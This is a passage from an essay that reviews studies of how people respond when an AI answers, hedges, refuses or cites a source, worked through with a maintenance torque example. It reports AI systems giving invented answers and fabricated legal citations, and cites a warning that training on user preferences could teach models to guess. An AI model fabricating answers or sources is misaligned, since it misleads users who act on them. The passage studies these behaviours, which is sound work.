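Deferring can also help. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% when people were told that the AI had deferred. The researchers suspect that people took the message to mean the image was hard and concentrated more. In both experiments the AI deferred to the person's judgment, not to a document, so the results are evidence about *q* but not *f*.

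Bondi and colleagues also found that people and the AI tended to fail on the same images. Without seeing the AI's predictions, people were right 66.3% of the time on images it had labelled correctly, and 50.5% on the others. If torque questions work similarly, the 40% break-even rate for the less accurate AI is too low and makes deferring look better than it is. For example, if the questions that lower the AI's accuracy to 80% also lower the user's from 70% to 50%, the break-even rate rises to 64%.

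The expected harm from deferring also depends on who ignores the deferral. If 85% of users follow it and the rest are novices who are right half the time, the expected harm is about 76. With the same 85% following it, the expected harm is about 8 if the rest are experts who are right 95% of the time.

### Checks that miss errors

A user can open the right page and still not notice that the AI's number is wrong. If a check catches an error with probability *d*, the first term of the full answer's expected harm becomes (1 − p)(1 − vd)L. With d = 0.6, the sourced answer has an expected harm of 35.5 instead of 25.5, so it keeps only about half of its advantage over the plain full answer.

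However, people may check more often when an answer is wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested different ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. With one of them, participants clicked links on 20.4% of trials with wrong answers and 11.8% of trials with right ones. If each click were a successful check, the expected harm from a full answer by the accurate AI would be about 40, compared with about 44 if people checked 11.8% of the time whether the answer was right or wrong. In the study's baseline design, click rates did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

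*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which workers choose how much effort to put into checking AI output. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, but workers weigh that effort against their own losses from errors, which can be much smaller than their employer's. In the model, a small change in a worker's ability can lead them to stop checking, and a better AI can leave the employer worse off.

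In the bolt example, suppose a wrong torque causes a loss of 1,000, of which the technician bears only 15. A lookup counts as a loss of 1, and the technician checks only when that is worthwhile for them. If the AI is right 90% of the time, an unchecked answer gives the technician an average loss of 1.5, so they check, and the total loss is 1. If the AI improves to 95%, their average loss from an unchecked answer falls to 0.75, so they stop checking, and the average total loss rises to 50.

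The same technician would follow a deferral if their memory was right 70% of the time, because their expected loss from guessing would be 4.5. They wouldn't follow it if their memory was right 95% of the time. Experienced users have the lowest break-even rate in the table, but they have the least personal reason to open the manual.

### A source that is out of date

If the user's copy of the manual is right with probability *r*, and users follow it whenever they open it, the expected harm per lookup is c + (1 − r)L. With r = 0.98, that is 21 instead of 1, and the first break-even rate in the table rises from 85% to 91%. Once the AI is right more than 97.9% of the time, a full answer has lower expected harm even if every user would check the manual when referred to it. Misreading a correct manual has the same effect as an error in the manual.

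If a sourced answer gives the current torque and the technician's copy has an old one, the mismatch is a reason to look for a newer revision. A technician who only gets a deferral sees just the old number and has no reason to doubt it. The formulas don't include this advantage of sourced answers.

### Users who go elsewhere

Some people will respond to a deferral by asking another AI. Using its answer unchecked reduces harm if that AI is right more often than they would have been alone, but increases harm if they would otherwise have opened the manual.

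Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tracked the browsing of 199 people who answered six questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Visiting other AI tools predicted higher accuracy, while visiting ordinary websites did not. But the link with other AI tools was clear only on questions the first chatbot had answered correctly. Consulting a second AI may have mostly reassured people about correct answers and exposed few wrong ones. The participants also already had an answer to compare, unlike someone who has just received a deferral.

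Users may also give up on an AI that keeps deferring, and the resulting harm can outweigh the benefit of any single deferral. If 60% of users follow the less accurate AI's deferrals, each deferral has an expected harm of 120.6 instead of 180.1, a reduction of 59.5. If a user who leaves then relies on memory for 20 later questions that the AI would have answered with 95% accuracy, leaving adds about 5,100 to expected harm. A 1.2% chance that a deferral drives the user away is therefore enough to cancel the reduction.

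*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* measured ratings and stated intentions, not whether people stopped using the AI, but its results suggest that how often the AI refuses matters. When the AI refused 2 of 18 questions, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When it refused 4, the same reasons made no significant difference. The harm from leaving also depends on where people go. A technician who moves to an equally accurate chatbot is no worse off in this calculation, and one who starts going straight to the manual is better off.

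## How users respond when an AI hedges or declines

A deferral can fail before the technician looks for the manual if it annoys them or makes them pay less attention to the system's next reply. Researchers have mostly measured how people respond to refusals and hedges by collecting ratings or counting how often people accept advice. The refusals in the two main experiments from 2026 named no document, so neither experiment can show how many people would have opened one.

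### Refusals compared with invented answers

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues had 599 US adults each rate 18 replies to questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written correct and false answers in advance. One group saw only answers, half of them false. The other four groups saw either two or four refusals among the 18 replies, with or without a reason. A refusal without a reason was only "I'm unable to answer that question." The table gives average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

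| Group | Correct answers | Invented answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

In every group that saw correct answers, invented answers and refusals, people liked correct answers best and refusals least. They preferred invented answers to refusals even though they rated the invented ones less accurate than the correct ones (about 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9). Nahar and colleagues suggest that people value a definite reply for its own sake, and warn that training a model on these preferences could teach it to guess.

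I would not read this as people knowingly choosing falsehoods, though.

An accuracy rating of 3.1 is just above the middle of the scale, so on average participants thought the false answers were passable. Someone who rates a false answer 3 out of 5 for satisfaction may half believe it. The wording of the satisfaction question also biased ratings against refusals, because it asked about "the AI's answer" and a refusal doesn't contain one. Participants also didn't need the answers for anything. A technician who has to sign for the work might well prefer a refusal to a wrong torque value, but only if they could tell it was wrong.

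Participants gave actual refusals very low scores but viewed refusals much more favorably when asked about them in general. They gave an average of 4.1 out of 5 to the statement that refusing is more ethical than risking false information. (This takes the published figure as a raw score, although the paper marks the item as reverse-coded.) They were neutral, at 3.0, on whether they would rather have some answer than none. A survey of opinions alone would have missed the low scores for actual refusals.

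People disliked the refusals, but their overall ratings of the system did not differ significantly between the five groups. These ratings combined 13 items, including whether people intended to use the AI again. The result slightly eases the concern that deferrals drive users away, though the typical session lasted only about 17 minutes and participants had no real work to finish.

When the AI declined some questions, people apparently didn't take this as a sign that it was surer of the answers it did give. Correct answers scored between 3.86 and 3.98 for accuracy across the five groups, and invented ones between 3.05 and 3.16, with no significant differences between groups. A company whose chatbot defers on doubtful torque values therefore shouldn't count on users trusting its other values more. The results also show no sign that deferrals make people over-rely on the remaining answers.

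### Giving a reason

In this experiment, the AI gave brief reasons for refusing: it couldn't find enough relevant information, or it had found conflicting information. These reasons clearly helped only when refusals were rare, and even then the explained refusals scored one point lower than invented answers.

Average satisfaction across all 18 replies was 3.21 in the group that received two explained refusals and 3.38 in the group that received none, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The refusals' own low ratings account for almost all of this gap, since replacing two replies rated 3.38 with two rated 1.91 lowers the average by 0.16. The refusals don't seem to have made people less satisfied with the other 16 replies.

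An assistant that deferred on every torque value could easily exceed four refusals in 18, the rate at which giving reasons stopped helping much in the experiment. But those reasons were generic, and people saw the same two repeatedly. A reason like "That depends on the serial number" shows the technician what to find out, so it may stay helpful longer when repeated. The experiment didn't test this, because none of its refusals included a reason specific to the question.

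Earlier work also suggests that the content of a refusal matters. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denial in two studies, one about things the model was technically unable to do and one about things its rules forbade. The styles were brief (with no reason given), factual, opinionated and diverting. People found the brief denial the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style, though people who like a diversion may still not follow it. This style is probably the closest of the four to a deferral, since both offer the user another direction.

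Bare refusals may also be becoming less common. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o, 72% of them identical, and found similar stock sentences in two Llama 3.1 models. Newer models vary their wording more and tend to give reasons. The lowest scores in the table may therefore apply less to current chatbots than to older ones, and the scores for explained refusals are the better guide.

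### People who want a definite answer

Psychologists use the term *need for cognitive closure* for a person's desire for definite answers and dislike of ambiguity. Nahar and colleagues measured it with six statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." The satisfaction gap between answers and refusals was nearly the same for people with a high need for closure (1.93 points, at one standard deviation above average) and people with a low one (1.96 points). The researchers had expected people with a high need to be especially unhappy with refusals.

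When rating the system as a whole, people with a high need for closure scored the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that sometimes did. People with an average or low need for closure did not rate them significantly differently.

People with a high need for closure were also worse at telling correct answers from invented ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with a low need. If a developer let each user's preferences decide how often the model defers, it would defer least often with people who are somewhat easier to mislead. The researchers advise against lowering the standard for answering to suit these users, and suggest giving them fuller explanations or clearer next steps instead. For the technician, a clear next step would be the task number.

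### Accepting advice after the AI has held back

People might follow an AI's advice less if it sometimes declines to give any. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or investing a retirement fund. Participants picked an option, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their choice. One group got advice on every decision, while the other saw only "No advice available" on two of the middle four.

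The researchers then counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

The effect of sometimes withholding advice depended on how expert people believed they were. Among the 115 who rated their own financial skills highest, 38.2% accepted the later advice if the AI had always given advice, and 53.3% if it had sometimes withheld it. Among the other 340, 73.4% accepted the later advice if the AI had always given advice, and 68.1% if it had sometimes withheld it.

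The statistically significant result is that holding back had a more positive effect on acceptance among self-rated experts than among everyone else (p = 0.016). The five-point fall among the others could easily be chance. The difference between the groups also depends on how strictly an expert is defined. It grew when the researchers counted only the most confident people as experts, and was no longer significant when they counted nearly half the sample. Actual skill, measured by people's accuracy before they saw the advice, did not detectably predict how they responded to an AI that held back.

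Holding back advice seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance more than it increased acceptance. When a self-rated expert's first choice was poor, acceptance rose from about 61% to 67% in the selective group and fell from about 57% to 41% in the constant one. The experts may have grown tired of constant advice, even though it was good. This comparison uses only 182 decisions, and the fall in the constant group was of borderline significance (p = 0.082).

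The AI withheld advice on randomly chosen decisions. This rules out two other explanations for people's later behaviour: that the questions without advice were harder, or that the advice people did receive was better because the bad advice had been withheld. But random withholding also differs from real deferral, which should occur mostly when the answer is doubtful or a fact is missing.

However, participants had read that the AI would advise only when its input would be highly valuable, which gave them a favorable explanation for a silence that in fact meant nothing. Users might respond worse to an AI that went silent without explanation.

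In the comparison group, which always got advice, the AI recommended a different good option on two of the middle decisions, whatever the person had chosen. People in this group therefore met about three disagreements in the first six decisions, compared with one in the selective group, and the self-rated experts among them may have been tired of being contradicted. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that experts who met more disagreement accepted less advice later. But with only 55 experts in the comparison group, their check could have missed a sizeable effect.

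Accepting advice more often did no harm here because the AI never recommended a bad option. On the last two decisions, self-rated experts ended up with a good option 87% of the time after selective advice and 78% after constant advice, although those given selective advice were already somewhat ahead before seeing it (71% against 65%). Everyone else ended up with a good option 85% of the time after selective advice and 90% after constant advice. If an AI is sometimes wrong, the same increase in acceptance could lead to more commission errors.

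### The effort of weighing advice

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the pattern to *cognitive burden*, the mental effort of dealing with advice. A confident person has to compare each recommendation with their own judgment and decide whether to give way. They avoid that effort when the AI says nothing. A less confident person gets no such relief, because they still face a hard decision, now without help.

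After the last decision, participants rated their burden using statements such as "It was difficult to assess when to rely on the AI." Self-rated experts reported an average burden of 2.64 out of 5 with constant advice and 2.14 with selective advice. The other participants averaged 2.81 with either type of advice. This difference between experts and the rest was significant. People who reported less burden also accepted more advice.

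The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. In the researchers' statistical model, lower burden raises experts' acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, out of a total rise of 15. They report that almost no other effect remains. But the model assumes that any remaining effect is the same for experts and everyone else, so a rise in one group and a fall in the other could cancel out. Participants also rated the burden after making their decisions, as the researchers acknowledge, and those who had happily accepted the advice may have remembered it as less work.

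Even if the account is right, it may not apply to answers that refer the user to a source. Participants who saw "No advice available" had nothing to do, whereas a technician told to "see task 55-10-04" has to find and read a page. An experienced mechanic might be glad to have one fewer opinion to consider and still resent having to look up the task. If less confident people really do become a little less receptive to advice after an AI declines, the effect falls on those who most need advice, such as apprentices.

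No independent team appears to have repeated either 2026 experiment. Wolczynski and colleagues first ran a pilot with 113 people, whose results were in the same direction, but it was too small to test their hypotheses. Nahar and colleagues have published their data and materials, so another team could rerun their experiment fairly cheaply with refusals that name a document.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

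Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how much the wording of a hedged answer matters. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers, with links, from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions, while the fourth group had no AI. In two of the AI groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but...").

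| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |

(The "no AI" group could agree with the AI only by coincidence, which makes 58.4% a useful baseline.)

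First-person hedges made a significant difference on all four measures compared with plain answers. Impersonal hedges moved agreement, accuracy and confidence in the same direction, but by less, and those differences could be due to chance. Within the group that saw impersonal hedges, however, people agreed with significantly fewer of the hedged answers (70.9%) than the plain ones (84.7%).

A further exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy rose because people followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Much of this benefit depends on the AI being wrong half the time, because the hedges appeared at random on right and wrong answers. If an AI is right 95% of the time, random hedges will mostly cast doubt on correct torque values. A technician with the manual open would lose only a few minutes, but one who relied on memory instead could end up worse off.

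The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, while the refusals in Nahar and colleagues' experiment had no significant effect on overall ratings. Frequency may explain part of the difference, since the hedges appeared in half of all answers and the refusals in at most 22%. One participant complained that the AI was "very non-committal".

Small changes in an answer's opening words can greatly affect how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

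"I'm not sure" nearly eliminated reliance in the study just described but barely reduced agreement in Kim and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that the hedges in the latter came before a full written answer with citations, which could restore some of the confidence lost to the hedge. Agreement is also a looser measure than reliance, because people can reach the AI's answer on their own. "Probably 38 Nm, but I could be wrong" might therefore have quite different effects as a complete reply and as the first line of a page about thread friction.

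### Longer answers and misplaced confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) examined the effect of length directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Across their main experiments, 301 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which participants couldn't see.

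People overestimated how often the answers were right when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. This could mislead a technician, because a wrong torque value can come with as much fluent text about vibration and lubricants as a right one.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied both the length of the explanations and how much doubt they expressed. When the stated doubt matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely the answers were to be right, and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues had placed their hedges at random, so they could show that people react to doubt, but not how well people use doubt that is informative. Steyvers and colleagues' result is more encouraging for answers with caveats, provided the model's confidence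 tracks its accuracy. However, their participants only made estimates and didn't have to act on the answers.

### What people do without an answer

Kim and colleagues also recorded what people consulted, so their experiment comes closer than the others to measuring whether people follow up on an answer. In the group that saw first-person hedges, people reported doing their own internet search on 34.1% of questions where the AI hedged and 23.0% where it didn't, a significant difference. The hedges seem to have prompted some people to search for themselves, but people did not click the AI's own links significantly more often after a hedge.

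People's own reports of reading the linked sources may be unreliable. In the raw data from the three AI groups, people clicked at least one link on 31% to 35% of questions, but said they had based their answer on reading the linked sources on 64% to 72%. Some may have counted reading the titles as reading the sources. One participant assumed the AI was right if a link's title gave the same answer.

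The group without AI is perhaps the most informative about deferrals, because its members had no AI answer to rely on. They reported searching the internet on about 93% of questions, compared with 19% for people who saw plain AI answers. They were also more accurate and faster, taking 1.57 minutes per question compared with 2.13. Their accuracy advantage might well have disappeared with a more reliable AI.

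That 93% is above the 85% break-even rate in the first torque example, but the rate in practice is probably lower. The researchers paid people to answer, chose questions that few laypeople could answer from memory, and let them search on the computer they were already using. No AI had just declined to help them. By contrast, an experienced mechanic may already have a torque value in mind and may have to cross the hangar to get the manual.

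## How often people open the sources an AI names

A technician who reads "38 Nm, from task 55-10-04, step 6" knows where to check the number. The arithmetic for sourced answers is based on the assumption that naming the source would raise the checking rate from 10% to 50%. Researchers have mostly measured how often people click on an AI's links or rest the pointer on them. Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking, because people can open a page without comparing it with the answer, or check without clicking by searching for the answer themselves.

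The experiments used web pages and short documents rather than manuals, codes or drug labels. They also gave people an answer, so they provide little evidence of how often people open a source when an AI points to it instead of answering in full.

### Clicks and hovers

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded how 12 undergraduates used the references in answers from nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The students read answers to questions such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and judged how accurate each answer was. Nobody told them to look at the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over and clicking on references, at about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were poor.

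The students' only job was to judge accuracy, which should have made them check more than usual, but nothing bad would happen if they were wrong about leaves. With 12 people, the ranking of the systems means little. ChatGPT also averaged 9.5 references per answer and DeepSeek 2.1, so students had more references to open when using ChatGPT.

Hovering was rarer in a larger experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. About two thirds of them saw answers with one or five numbered citations, and could hover over a number to see the web address of the source. These participants hovered over citations in 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and 42% of them did so at least once. The researchers call this checking, but hovering shows only the address. A technician who hovered over the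 citation for a torque value could see that it links to the manufacturer's website, but not whether the manufacturer gives that value.

People clicked more often in an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). Each of 308 US adults answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water, with help from a fictional AI called Theta that was right on four. Half of Theta's answers came with three links, and people opened at least one link for 22% to 28% of those answers, depending on the type of answer. The researchers had asked them not to search the web, so the links were the only permitted way to check. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could.

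Yazan and colleagues let people check a chatbot's answers however they liked and logged the pages they visited. People visited at least one page outside the experiment on about 62% of questions. They opened an average of 1.7 ordinary web pages per question, but only 1% of those visits came from the chatbot's own links, or roughly 20 visits across 1,194 answers. The links worked, because the researchers had discarded prepared answers with broken ones. The page also had a button that opened a Google search for the question, and people seem to have preferred searching.

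| Study | People | What counted | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 | Clicking a reference | About 12% with ChatGPT, less with the others |
| Ding and colleagues | 197 who saw citations | Hovering over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| Kim and colleagues | 308 | Opening at least one of the AI's links | 22–28% of answers with links |
| Yazan and colleagues | 199 | Visiting any outside page, including other AI tools | About 62% of questions |

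Counting clicks on an AI's links can therefore greatly understate how much people check. For a technician, though, a web search is a weaker check than opening the named task in the manual. The search may turn up a forum post or an old revision of the manual, and the technician can easily mistake agreement between two wrong sources for confirmation.

### What a visible citation does to trust

Most people who see a citation never open it, but it can still affect them. Ding and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw relevant citations, while others saw citations drawn at random from other people's questions. To get the relevant citations, the researchers ran ChatGPT's finished answers through Google and attached the top results, so even these citations weren't the basis for the answers.

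People rarely hovered over citations, though they couldn't otherwise see where one led. They still trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, which is slightly puzzling given how rarely they checked. Perhaps those who found one irrelevant address became warier of later answers too. When people did hover over random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

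These results are probably less certain than the published statistics suggest, because the main comparison treats about 3,000 ratings as independent when they came from 303 people who each gave about ten. Still, a bracketed citation after "38 Nm" could make readers more likely to believe the torque value, even if the link leads to a page about a different aircraft.

People also gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from a theory that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them, which implies that doubt leads people to check. But an unexpected address could also have created the doubt, and the experiment can't show which came first.

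Kim and colleagues studied both what people did with Theta's answers and how they felt about them. They varied whether the answers included an explanation, sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people chose the right answer and how confident they were when Theta was wrong.

| Theta's answer included | Right answers when Theta was right | Right answers when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
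|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 |

(Accuracy is low in the middle column partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong on their own.)

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers. The explanation may have made people feel less need to look further. They opened links slightly less often when there was one, though that difference could be due to chance.

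Including an explanation in a sourced answer can still help people choose correctly. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the percentages in the table imply that people would choose correctly about 77% of the time with both sources and an explanation, and about 71% with sources alone. With the explanation, people accept more of the AI's wrong answers, but also more of its right answers, which are far more common.

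When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources also made participants as a group more confident in their answers, though 68% of those who saw sources still answered incorrectly. A technician in that position might be less likely to ask a colleague. There is a hint of this in the experiment, where 47% of people who saw sources under these conditions wrote a follow-up question, compared with 65% of those who saw none.

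### What people gain by opening the source

Kim and colleagues also compared people who opened a link with people who saw links but didn't open any. Those who opened a link chose correctly more often, both when Theta was wrong (37.0% versus 24.2%) and when it was right (81.7% versus 74.8%). They also spent about twice as long on the question, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1.

People chose whether to click, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of opening a source. They may have clicked when they already had doubts, or the people who click may be more careful. People who saw links but opened none also did slightly better when the AI's answer was wrong than people who saw no links (24.2% compared with 19.5%). Some may have picked up hints from the web addresses.

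Even so, it is discouraging that only 37.0% of people who opened at least one link ended up with the right answer, since the links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. If these people would otherwise have been right as often as those who opened none, opening a source corrected only about one in six wrong answers.

The most pessimistic case in the earlier arithmetic assumed that a check catches 60% of errors. In this experiment, an average of 26% of users opened the source. At that rate, if opening the source catches 17% of errors and the AI is right 95% of the time, a sourced answer has an expected harm of about 48, compared with 50 for an answer that nobody checks. The figure for a precise citation is probably better, because comparing 38 with the number in step 6 of a maintenance task should be much easier than finding a fact somewhere on one of three web pages, but none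 of these studies measured it.

People sometimes catch an AI's errors by checking its sources. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One participant asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held double the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. The participant accepted its answer at first, then looked at the sources, noticed the mistake and corrected it. Participants reached a right answer after ChatGPT gave a wrong one 11 times, and seven of those cases involved checking sources.

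An attentive reader can also find some errors from the reply alone. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones. The contradictions apparently helped people reject wrong answers, but they arose naturally and on only three questions, which may have differed in other ways.

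In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use AI tools for their own work and saw how checking a source can go wrong. Some links led to missing or wrong pages, and some references didn't exist. Others had relevant titles but didn't address the question. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory", the phrase ChatGPT had used, and found nothing until they dropped the last word, because the term in the paper was just "mind perception". Other participants' searches also failed because the AI had reworded the source. A technician who searches a manual for the AI's wording could fail in the same way and conclude that the manual doesn't cover the job.

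### Who checks, and when

Yazan and colleagues studied whether checking depends more on the answer or on the person. They gave each participant either a neutral chatbot or a warm one, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!"

Checking was largely a personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited an ordinary website for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether they checked. Trust in chatbots was the strongest measured predictor. People with more trust were less likely to visit other sites and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions.

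The researchers treat this as trust that people had before the task, but they measured it afterward. Trust may be partly a result of checking, since someone who had checked and found several chatbot errors would presumably report less trust. People's habits stayed steady across six questions, which is better evidence that checking depends more on the person than on the answer.

People were also somewhat more likely to visit ordinary websites if they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. This judgment wasn't very reliable. It led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Familiarity with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" didn't predict who checked, although people who knew more of these terms did better when the chatbot was wrong.

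The warm style had no clear effect on checking. But people agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often, and few mentioned its tone when asked how they had decided what to trust. The sample probably isn't typical, since most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install tracking software.

If these habits carry over to maintenance, a single checking rate is misleading because it hides differences between technicians. These results suggest that at a rate of 40%, two technicians in five would check nearly every bolt and some of the others would check none, rather than every technician checking two bolts in five. Errors would then get through repeatedly in the same technicians' work, and a supervisor who saw only the average would not know who those technicians were.

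*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) also found a link with trust. In its fact-checking experiment, people who trusted the AI more said they used its explanations more and the underlying documents less. The correlations were fairly weak (0.26 and −0.29), and participants again answered the trust questions at the end.

A technician's employer might well provide the AI, perhaps as a search tool for its own manuals. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to AI systems that organisations offer to their staff, customers or patients. Users may reasonably assume that someone has vetted the answers. Whether an employer's name on the tool makes people check less is still unknown, because few studies have tested such systems directly and most of the evidence comes from experiments with chatbots.

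Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it. All 18 studies in their main table look at whether people acted on the AI's output, but only six look at checking and two at doubt. When a study finds that people accepted a wrong torque value, researchers usually can't tell whether those people never doubted it, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error, and each problem would need a different remedy. The review also found no study that compared different kinds of content, so nobody knows whether people check a number more readily than a general description.

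Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed 16 researchers, who gave some reasons for not checking. Six put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, thesis or other output. Six noticed mistakes and let them pass, including one who saw that ChatGPT had named the wrong version of a model but thought it made no difference. Another confirmed one quotation and then didn't check the next two. Nine said they didn't trust these tools but used them anyway because they were useful. The study gives no checking rate, and its sample would be too small for a reliable one.

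A researcher who is writing a draft and will come back to the source can reasonably put off checking it. Waiting is much riskier for a technician, who may tighten a bolt based on the answer before checking the source.

### Using the AI's verdict or doing more research

Warren and colleagues tested a choice closer to the technician's, between accepting an AI's verdict and looking further. They showed 208 people eight claims, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the uncertainty. Participants could click to open two short evidence documents on the same page. They had five minutes to choose "use AI prediction" or "do more research".

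Participants used the AI's verdict 62.6% of the time when its stated certainty was above 50%, and 46.5% of the time when it was below. The AI was no more accurate on the high-certainty claims, because the researchers had balanced certainty across right and wrong verdicts. Higher stated certainty therefore increased use by 16 percentage points without helping participants tell right verdicts from wrong ones. They were still able to do so in other ways, using 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones.

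The evidence documents probably explain much of that difference. In the experiment, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. These rates are far above those for links in the other studies. The documents were easy to open because they were on the page, and the purpose of the task was to judge evidence. People who saw no real explanation opened all the evidence 83% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for those who saw one. In both this experiment and Theta's, people seem to have partly relied on a fluent explanation instead of looking at the sources.

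Choosing "do more research" isn't the same as following a deferral. It cost participants nothing, because no research followed and they simply moved on to the next claim. Some of those who chose it had already decided that the AI was wrong, which was one of the reasons they could give afterwards. A technician who would press such a button might still not cross the hangar for the manual. (Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, reprints the same experiment, so it isn't a second result.)

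### Lawyers who filed invented citations

Some lawyers have filed AI-generated citations to cases that don't exist, despite having strong reasons to check them. Lawyers have a professional duty to verify what they file, and the other side has a strong incentive to look for mistakes. An invented case is also easier to detect than a subtly wrong number, because a search for it should find nothing.

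Blanchard and colleagues list several examples. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York imposed sanctions over invented citations. In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), a child custody dispute in British Columbia, the court ordered a lawyer who had submitted citations made up by ChatGPT to pay costs and audit all their files. In *Ko v. Li* (2025), an Ontario judge ordered a lawyer to explain why the court should not hold them in contempt. According to the review, courts have treated such filings as failures of professional verification and have not accepted the tool's error as an excuse.

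The law can treat customers of a business differently. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information its chatbot had given a customer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations, which listed 1,434 cases worldwide on 14 May 2026, according to Blanchard and colleagues. The cases show that a duty to check and the prospect of public embarrassment don't always get people to open the source. They don't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI, how many invented citations courts have missed, or how many of the 1,434 cases involved people representing themselves. The database also leaves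 out lawyers who looked up every citation and deleted the invented ones before filing.

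## Aircraft technicians and the maintenance manual

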